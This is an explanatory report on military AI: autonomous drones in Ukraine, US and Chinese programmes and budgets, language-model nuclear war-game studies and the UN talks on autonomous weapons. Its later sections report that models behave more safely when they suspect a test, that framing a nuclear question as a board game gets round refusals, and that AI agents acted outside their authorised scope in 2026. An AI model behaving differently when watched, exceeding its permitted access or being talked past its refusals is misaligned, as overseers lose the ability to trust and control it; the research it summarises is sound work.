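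Engineers on both sides first changed radio frequencies, but their opponents soon learned to jam the new ones. The engineers then adopted two longer-lasting solutions. One is to connect the drone to its pilot by a thin fibre-optic cable, which unwinds for ten kilometres or more and cannot be jammed. Russia used such drones widely before Ukraine did. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, but it keeps a person in control until impact.

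The other solution is to let the drone guide itself over the last stretch, which engineers call terminal guidance:

1. The pilot flies the drone by radio until the target appears on the screen.
2. The pilot marks the target with a box.
3. A small computer on the drone follows the pattern inside the box from one video frame to the next and steers towards it.
4. If the radio link fails, the drone continues.

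In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that terminal guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, an army needs one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. Her figures don't come from controlled trials, and drone makers have a reason to favour high numbers. Even a much smaller improvement would justify the extra computer, which costs little compared with the drones it saves.

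Jamming doesn't make autonomy inevitable, since pilots can control drones through fibre-optic cables instead. But autonomy, unlike a cable, lets one pilot launch several drones in turn and reduces the training pilots need.

### What the machine does and what people still decide

Most "AI drones" in Ukraine are not autonomous weapons, because the pilot chooses the target and the software only guides the drone to it in the final approach. A heat-seeking missile similarly attacks the aircraft chosen by the pilot who fires it. The important change comes when software selects the target after launch.

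| Function | What the software does | What a person does | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Compares the ground below with a stored map | Chooses the target and route | No |
| Terminal guidance | Follows a marked object | Marks the object | No |
| Target recognition | Points out possible vehicles or soldiers | Approves the attack | No |
| Independent search | Finds and attacks an object of a given type | Chooses the area and type before launch | Yes |

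The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both reportedly tried drones that select their own targets. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself using a small Nvidia computer. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, and outsiders can't tell how often the drone attacks without a person's approval. Ukrainian developers have built similar functions, although officials generally say that a person still authorises strikes.

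Ukrainian units also use swarm software from the company Swarmer, usually with a few drones at a time. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that soldiers set the target area and the drones then coordinated when each would strike. In such an attack, a person approves the mission but may not decide on each strike.

Neither army publishes the share of its drones that can guide themselves. Bondar counted about 10,000 AI-guided drones among the nearly two million that Ukraine acquired in 2024, or roughly 0.5 percent. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would send 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. Several Ukrainian firms also mass-produce such modules. Terminal guidance is therefore ordinary equipment in 2026, but drones under direct human control probably still carry out most attacks. Judging by public evidence, drones that search for targets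 on their own are still rare.

This competition moves quickly because soldiers tell manufacturers within days what has failed, and a new jammer can make a drone model useless in weeks. Each side also copies how the other organises its forces. Ukraine set up a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025.

### Replicator and its successor

The Pentagon's first attempt to buy autonomous systems in bulk was a response to China. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable machines within two years. She said they would offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) found little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the United States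 would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years.

By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had received hundreds of systems rather than thousands. Some were unreliable or too expensive, and engineers struggled to write software that could control many kinds of drone together. In Navy trials off California that year, according to Reuters, one drone boat stopped unexpectedly and another crashed into it. The programme's record supports sceptics who think armed forces adopt new weapons slowly, even when a rival gives them reason to hurry.

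The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over from Replicator. For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion under DAWG's name, up from $225.9 million the year before. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new figure combines all the department's uncrewed systems for the first time. In its 2026 request, the Pentagon put its total spending on autonomy at $13.4 billion, so the real increase in requested funding is probably closer to fourfold than to the more than 24,000 percent reported by DefenseScoop (2026).

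That is still very fast, though most of the money would not go to autonomy. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* gives a breakdown:

| Purpose | Amount requested |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defences against drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
| "Collaborative autonomy" | $4.5 billion |
| Staff and institutions | $4.3 billion |

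In December 2025 the Pentagon also began Drone Dominance, a $1 billion programme to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years. At about $2,900 each, the drones are cheap enough that an army can afford to lose most of them.

### Requested and enacted

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of the money for DAWG depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists $350 billion of such funding in the Pentagon's $1.45 trillion request. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns $102.5 billion of the $350 billion to "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy".

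Congress has not agreed to the Pentagon's request for DAWG. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that Senator Mitch McConnell, who chaired the Senate's defence spending panel, said in June 2026 that a new reconciliation bill with defence money was "not an option". The House later adopted a budget plan that allows only $60 billion for defence, and the Senate had not adopted one by mid-November. In its regular spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee gave DAWG $1 billion, which is less than 2 percent of what the Pentagon wanted but over four times the 2026 amount.

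Even that bill is not law, and a temporary measure holds spending at 2026 levels until 11 December and generally forbids new programmes, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Adam Smith, the likely new chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, wants a national security approach that does not need a budget above $1 trillion.

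Congress has funded some autonomous systems elsewhere. Its 2025 reconciliation law provided $1 billion to expand production of one-way attack drones and $145 million for AI to guide those drones and naval systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House committee would also nearly match the $2.58 billion requested for uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said the department might give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones if reconciliation fails. This suggests the plans don't depend entirely on new money.

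### Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's targeting doctrine

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development begins and again before the military uses them. Some are exempt, including operator-supervised defenses such as Phalanx. Drones with terminal guidance generally count as "semi-autonomous" and are also exempt. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

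Outsiders can't tell how demanding the Pentagon's assessment of autonomous weapons is. When Bajak asked in 2023 whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, a spokeswoman would not say. People still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, so Tan (2026) argued for updating the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

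In June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive. He wanted it to account for AI's rapid progress, the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported. The revision was due in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of the joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not announce. Its drafters expect a move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI starts it while a person monitors. They wrote that the speed of war and enemies' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but also warned of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's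 AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

This is good evidence that beliefs about rivals influence American planning. There is also some evidence that haste has reduced checks. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half, calling much of its work redundant. Two months later he withdrew rules that slowed drone purchases. He justified this by saying that America's adversaries together made millions of cheap drones a year. Neither decision shows that officials have put an untested autonomous weapon into service.

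### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The new combatant command would have powers over buying and deploying autonomous systems similar to those of a military service, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). The Pentagon's 11 existing combatant commands mostly leave purchasing to the services. The team preparing the command, Project Agincourt, is led by Owen West, who took leave as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL.

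Hegseth justified the plan mainly by pointing to the war in Ukraine. He said the lesson of that war was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants operators and engineers to revise weapons together while the operators are using them. This method has worked for Ukraine, where a faulty drone usually wastes a few hundred dollars. It would be riskier for larger weapons that choose their own targets, because a fault could kill people before anyone corrected it.

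The Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet exist. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that West and Strasiser, in a memo of 30 November, set 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating and 7 January as the deadline for nominating a commander. A new combatant command needs legislation. The Senate's defence bill would authorise a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, but the House bill would not, and neither is law. The two officials wrote that if Congress did not act, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already had.

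### China's swarms

China's early swarm demonstrations came soon after American ones. In October 2016 the US military released 103 small Perdix drones from fighter jets. In June 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 and claimed a record. In 2020 one of its institutes showed a truck with 48 launch tubes for small attack drones.

More recent displays are larger. At a parade in September 2025, the PLA showed uncrewed combat aircraft, robot "wolves" and large underwater drones. The Jiutian, a big drone designed to carry dozens of smaller ones, first flew that December. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that one soldier had supervised more than 200 drones in a test. Such a demonstration shows that the drones can fly together in conditions the organisers chose, but not how they would perform against jamming or an enemy swarm. Governments may also exaggerate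 new weapons to deter rivals, as Khrushchev did with missiles.

China's procurement is harder to judge because the PLA contracts that McFaul and colleagues collected don't include secret purchases. A Chinese manufacturer reportedly disclosed a government order for nearly a million one-way drones by 2026, but neither the PLA nor independent observers have confirmed it. China could produce that many, since its factories make most of the world's small civilian drones and supply many of the motors, batteries and cameras that Ukraine and Russia use.

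The Chinese government's stated policy leaves it considerable freedom. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. They later described unacceptable autonomous weapons as having several features, including that nobody can stop them once activated and that they can learn beyond what people expect. Almost no drone now in use would fit that description. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government wrote that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon.

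Taiwan gives the United States and China a reason to react to each other's drones. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded, which would buy time for other forces to arrive. The PLA would need more drones and jammers to overcome this defence and cross the strait, and American planners would then see a greater threat to Taiwan. If both sides filled the strait with autonomous swarms, it would also be a likely place for a flash war.

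### Whether this is an arms race

Russia and Ukraine meet all three parts of the test for an arms race. They are at war, they increased drone production from thousands to millions in about three years, and each quickly responds to the other's jammers, cables and guidance systems. Some scholars reserve the term "arms race" for peacetime and would call this wartime adaptation. Under either description, the two countries are competing over drones in general, and autonomy is one of several ways to gain an advantage.

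The evidence on the United States and China is mixed.

| Part of the test | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Both prepare for a possible war over Taiwan | None of importance |
| Unusual speed | A fourfold rise in American requests; larger Chinese swarms | Congress has approved little of the money; Chinese spending is unknown |
| Response to each other | Replicator; the new targeting doctrine; early swarm demonstrations | American officials now cite Ukraine at least as often as China |

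In Richardson's model, *k* measures how strongly a country responds to its rival's arms, and *g* represents its reasons to arm regardless of what the rival has. The war in Ukraine has raised *g* for both the United States and China. When Pentagon official Whitney explained the 2027 request to DefenseScoop, he cited fights between drones in Ukraine and the need to protect American forces. After watching that war, the Pentagon would want cheap drones even if China bought none. The American and Chinese build-ups could therefore look like a race even if each country was mostly learning from the war in Ukraine.

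The United States and China are competing in autonomous weapons and have begun to respond to each other, but public evidence does not yet establish a full arms race. Stronger evidence would be several years of enacted budgets that rise quickly after news of the other side's purchases, or a decision by one country to remove human approval because the other had done so. The April 2026 doctrine anticipates such a decision.

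### Scharre's argument

Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that no AI arms race was under way. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires the military spending of two or more rivals to grow abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. In past arms races, spending typically grew by more than 10 percent a year. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon was spending about $5 billion a year on AI research and development, or roughly 0.7 percent of its budget. He also thought the word "arms" was misleading because AI is a general-purpose technology with many military uses besides weapons.

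Scharre's argument about money holds for the budgets Congress has enacted, but would be much weaker if Congress granted the 2027 request. The $53.6 billion requested for uncrewed systems would be 3.7 percent of the Pentagon's total. Much of that is for ordinary drones and logistics, and the part labelled collaborative autonomy is only 0.3 percent. But all the "next generation technology" money comes to about 7 percent, ten times the share Scharre cited. These categories don't match the one he used, so the comparison is rough.

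Public figures for overall defence spending also don't show the United States and China speeding up together. The American request is 44 percent above the 2026 level, but much of the increase would pay for minerals, munitions and other things with little connection to AI. China's official defence budget has risen by about 7 percent a year, though many foreign analysts believe the true figure is higher.

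Scharre's objection to the word "arms" applies well to language models that sort intelligence or plan supply routes, but not to attack drones, which are weapons. He also warned that countries could cut corners on safety without being in an arms race as Wallace defined it, because the fear that a rival will deploy first is enough. The events of the past five years have made this warning more convincing. Officials have already cited enemies' progress to justify faster purchases and a move towards full autonomy, even though most of the money for an arms race has only been requested.

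### Drones and frontier models

The competition in autonomous drones overlaps with the one in frontier models but requires different resources. Both use Nvidia's products, for example, but a frontier developer trains its models on many thousands of data-centre chips, while a drone carries a low-power computer the size of a bank card. Recovered Russian drones have contained Nvidia modules despite sanctions.

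Drone software and language models both depend on neural networks, but the program that follows a truck through a drone's camera is a small network built for a single task. Its makers need recordings from the battlefield, whereas a frontier developer needs enormous amounts of text and computing power. For drone makers, such recordings may be worth more than access to the best language model. In January 2026 Ukraine opened a platform, built with Palantir, where companies can train models on its combat data.

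Companies and their leaders form a stronger link between frontier AI and autonomous weapons. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI develops frontier models, is a co-director of Project Meridian, which Hegseth created to study future warfare. Another co-director is Palmer Luckey of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and partnered with OpenAI in 2024 to improve defences against drones. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, runs a company that makes drones for Ukraine. In early 2026 journalists reported that SpaceX and its AI subsidiary had entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for drone swarms. In such a system, a language model would turn a commander's words into instructions, and other software would fly the drones.

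There is little sign that either the competition in autonomous drones or the one in frontier AI drives the other. The $4.5 billion requested for collaborative autonomy is less than a twentieth of what Amazon alone planned to invest in 2025, so drone funding is unlikely to set the pace of frontier AI. Ukraine's engineers solved the problem of jamming without a frontier model. Better language models may speed up drone development by writing software and planning missions, but falling prices for small computers and cameras have probably mattered more so far.

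The war in Ukraine suggests that keeping up in drones takes factories, batteries and engineers who can fix a guidance program within a week. When Hegseth announced the new command, he credited "cheap compute, superintelligence" and commercial manufacturing with making precise weapons cheap. He probably meant AI in general, which is how the White House now uses "superintelligence", but a listener could still conclude that the United States needs superintelligence to keep up in drones.

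## Language models in simulated crises

Large language models play little part in guiding attack drones, but the staffs who advise commanders and governments in a crisis may well use them, and bad advice then could start or widen a war. Governments keep most such uses secret, so researchers have tested the models in war games instead.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the design. In each game, one model played all eight countries, each with its own history and aims. Every day each country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and a language model described the consequences. The researchers scored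 each action on a scale from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in games that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each combination of model and starting scenario ten times.

All five models escalated early in the games, sometimes suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. It adds that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models.

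Unlike Rivera's games, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with human players. Teams drawn from 214 national-security experts played a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China, and OpenAI's models simulated teams in the same game. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions, but the models could be more aggressive on the others. The result depended on which model the researchers used and whether they asked it for a decision directly or first had it write out a discussion among the players. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, so these models were poor substitutes for any particular leader.

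### One of Payne's nuclear games

The models in those experiments are now long out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. He ran 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

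In one of the deadline games, GPT-5.2 played against Gemini. Their countries loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads and a cautious president who worried about his image. The other had 347 warheads but a much larger army, and was led by an unpredictable premier. Each model was told that its opponent was trying to overthrow its government and that the game would end after 20 turns. The scenario text mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons, but also stated that when a nation faces annihilation, "all options must be considered".

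Both models followed the same steps every turn:

1. Assess the situation and how far to trust the opponent.
2. Predict the opponent's next action.
3. Announce an intention, called a signal, and privately choose an action, which could be different.

The menu had 30 actions: eight concessions, a return to the positions before the crisis, and 21 steps of escalation. The models received written descriptions of the actions. Payne also gave each action a score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but the models were not given the scores. A first nuclear strike on a military target had a score of 450.

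The models moved simultaneously, and whichever chose the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of five points won the game outright. Threats to destroy cities, worth 850 or 950, counted as only 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Every nuclear action, even a warning, had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that raised it by one to three steps. The opponent saw the result but did not know it was an accident.

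By turn 17 the deadline was close, and GPT-5.2 would soon write that it was losing on territory.

| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's action |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Nuclear posturing (175) | Nuclear posturing (175) |
| 18 | Nuclear threat (350) | Major conventional operations (80) |
| 19 | Expanded nuclear campaign (725) | Expanded nuclear campaign (725), which an accident raised to strategic nuclear war (1,000) |

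Gemini had identified that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, and predicted an all-out conventional attack. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.2 described its nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned the strikes into an attack on cities, and GPT-5.2 won.

Payne thinks GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint. But on turn 19 its signal matched the action it chose, and the reasoning he quotes contains no plan to deceive. That reasoning mentions the approaching end of the game and the territory GPT-5.2 had lost, which explain the attack more simply.

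### What the rules rewarded

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's games. Full nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents. When one model took a nuclear action, its opponent backed down only about a quarter of the time. After an accident, no model told its opponent that the escalation had been unintended.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, a result Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The rules explain much of this. The player who escalates less loses territory, and a player who loses enough territory loses the game, but players lose no points for civilian deaths. A model playing to win under these rules will avoid concessions, regardless of what it might advise a real government to do.

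The rules do not explain everything, because GPT-5.2 often held back when that was a losing strategy. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. Payne suggests that OpenAI's safety training made the model reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He can't check this without access to the training. The deadline scenarios were also more alarming in other ways, and one included a warning of an imminent nuclear attack, so time pressure may not have been the only cause of the change.

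### A contrary result

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and Scale AI, found much more restraint. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied which country was making the decision and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose among five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, though the models threatened it in 8 to 22 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had used nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games in Payne's study.

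In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the final move in a contest over a resource against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch always won the contest and brought no retaliation. He ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times, and five of the nine models launched in most runs under every condition.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so its results show how much the set-up matters.

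| What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| One multiple-choice question, with no score | Under 2% of answers |
| A game of up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| A game with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| One last move against a defenceless enemy | 93–100% of answers |

Part of the difference arises because some experiments count answers and others count whole games. If a model had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 20 turns, it would use them at least once in about a third of games. That could account for the 17 percent, but not the 100 percent. No single figure adequately describes how warlike GPT-5.2 is.

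### Prompts and menus

Small changes to a prompt, the text a user gives the model, can change the result. In one of Touchent's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to launch, but it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When he told it to reason in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. When he told it to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt, the rate was 37 percent. In Japanese it often wrote about moral cost and civilian deaths, which the prompt never mentioned.

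The models' answers also depend on which country they advise. Jensen and colleagues found that the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, but 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. But an earlier study by Jensen, which Elbaum and Panter describe, found models most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

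In the 2026 study, the same model sometimes answered the same question differently from one run to the next, which a staff officer who asked only once would have no way to notice. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Limiting models to a fixed set of answers can also make them look less flexible than they are. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. In all 14 arms-control answers, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, but the original question had only let them cooperate or refuse. Leaders in a real crisis can also ask for more information, consult allies or make a private offer.

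### Models that suspect a test

A model may choose violence in a war game that it would not recommend in reality, because nobody dies in the game. Touchent presented his scenario as an academic board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about launching a nuclear strike. The high launch rates he found are therefore poor evidence of how those models would respond to a government that asked directly, but they suggest that a user can get around a refusal by presenting the question as a game.

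A model that suspects it is being tested for safety may behave better than usual. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39 percent of those where it didn't. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 showed more awareness of being tested in traditional evaluations than in ordinary use. Awareness of an artificial setting could make a war game overstate or understate the danger, and researchers can't yet tell which effect is stronger.

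### The missing human comparison

Payne's finding that models readily use nuclear weapons would mean more if people had played the same games under the same rules, because people might also have used nuclear weapons when the rules rewarded it. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models', partly because experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need many experts.

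Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with people, using four exercises that business students had played. The exercises covered topics including Taiwan, the Arctic and the Middle East. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of cases in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Students and models both chose harsher actions as the exercises went on, although the models explained theirs mostly in terms of cooperation and stability. Only one group of students played each role, so a second group might have disagreed with the first as often as the models did. Students' choices are also a weak guide to what experienced officials would do.

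### Instructions and training that reduced escalation

Elbaum and Panter showed that simple changes can make a model much less aggressive. They repeated Rivera's peaceful scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. Telling the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. Asking it to balance aims against risks cut the score by 28 percent, and giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 percent.

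They also lowered the model's "temperature", which controls how random its choice of words is. At close to zero, the escalation score fell by 48 percent and the results varied less. But consistent advice isn't necessarily peaceful. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use more often than any other model.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model in one scenario is weak evidence for that conclusion. Even with their most effective instruction, the countries escalated over the 14 days. The study did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and constant restraint can be a disadvantage, as it was for GPT-5.2 when Payne's other models exploited it. Users can also make a model more aggressive, not just less, with a one-sentence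 instruction.

Of the five models Rivera tested, GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was also the only one whose developer had not trained it with human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. This suggests that ordinary safety training helps limit escalation, but the models also differed in other ways that could explain the result.

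### From advice to action

In these experiments, the model's choice counted as the decision. In a real government, people would normally decide whether to act on the model's advice, and none of the studies tested whether officials would follow it. Automation bias gives some reason to think that hurried officials would. Models have already helped sort targets in a real war, so they can influence what a commander considers first even without authority to attack. For now, a misleading summary or a shortlist that omits the best diplomatic option is a more realistic danger than a model that launches missiles.

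The danger grows if a model can act on its own. In 2026, AI agents from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, acted outside their authorised scope on real computer systems. One incident, at Britain's AI Security Institute in July, involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that, in simulated follow-up tests, most models often considered whether the internet services they reached were real.

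These incidents are a stronger argument for caution than the war games, because an agent on a network can find actions outside the fixed list that a game offers, and those may be worse. Written instructions reduced escalation in Elbaum and Panter's games, but the incidents suggest that armed forces should not rely on instructions alone. If they give a model access to command systems, the limits should be outside the model, for example in a separate system that blocks each order until a person approves it.

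### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now promised this in some form.

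The Biden–Xi statement is a political promise, not a treaty. It does not define human control or give either country a way to check what the other has automated. Jensen and colleagues still counted both countries among the seven in August 2026. A US law of December 2024 also makes it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. But the more detailed ban that accompanied Biden's AI memorandum may have lapsed when President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026, and the published part of the new one contains no such ban.

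The promises also leave out much of what happens before a decision. A government could keep its promise and still use AI to interpret missile warnings, estimate an enemy's intentions or have a language model draft the options that a president has a few minutes to choose from. During Petrov's false alarm, the warning came from machines even though people controlled the Soviet nuclear weapons.

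## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Most nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but governments have not agreed on a similar promise for other weapons. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Most of the CCW's limits are in its five protocols, which cover particular weapons or hazards, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it.

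CCW members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that all the others support. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) points out that any agreement is therefore likely to be limited to what the least willing members will accept. But the rule also gives military powers a reason to take part. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all members, and they might avoid a forum where smaller states could outvote them.

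The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. However, Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Governments disagree on whether existing law deals with this uncertainty well enough.

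### From guiding principles to a draft text

In 2016 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons created a Group of Governmental Experts, made up of diplomats, military lawyers and technical advisers. In 2019 the members endorsed 11 guiding principles, which affirmed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles did not ban anything or define an autonomous weapon.

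In 2023 the members told the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over the next three years and kept revising a single draft. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person has set the type of target in advance. The definition would include a drone sent to find and attack tanks on its own, but probably not one that follows a tank its pilot has marked.

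States disagreed even over the word "lethal". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Brazil, Norway, New Zealand and others wanted to drop it because the laws of war do not distinguish between weapons that kill and those that don't. In den Bosch kept the word but added that the definition also covers weapons that only injure people or damage objects.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026, after Russia and the United States insisted on late changes. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the two countries removed, among other things, references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable and explainable. They also forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a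 Washington Post report.

In den Bosch still called the outcome "monumental" when he presented it later that month, according to the machine transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The governments had agreed on a definition for the first time, and had agreed that complying with the law requires human judgment and control. Italy's delegate noted that people can exercise this control "directly or indirectly", which could allow weapons that nobody supervises during an attack.

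### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most governments in the talks favour a "two-tier" approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. The December 2025 draft bans the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, such as those that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects commanders cannot anticipate and limit. Under the draft, states should maintain "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for all other autonomous weapons. They should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission and that operators can deactivate it in time.

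The ban adds little to existing law, which already prohibits using weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. The rules on area and duration are more specific and could change how armies use drones, but the draft mostly says that states "should" follow them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a treaty to go further, to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the others to targeting "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which are military however they are being used. The table applies both texts to four examples.

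| What the weapon attacks by itself | December 2025 draft | With the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles approaching a ship | Allowed with controls | Allowed with controls |
| Tanks in a defined area | Allowed with controls | Allowed with controls |
| Trucks in a defined area | Allowed if it can spare civilian trucks | Banned, because trucks are not military by nature |
| Soldiers in a defined area | Not banned if it can spare civilians, the wounded and those surrendering | Banned |

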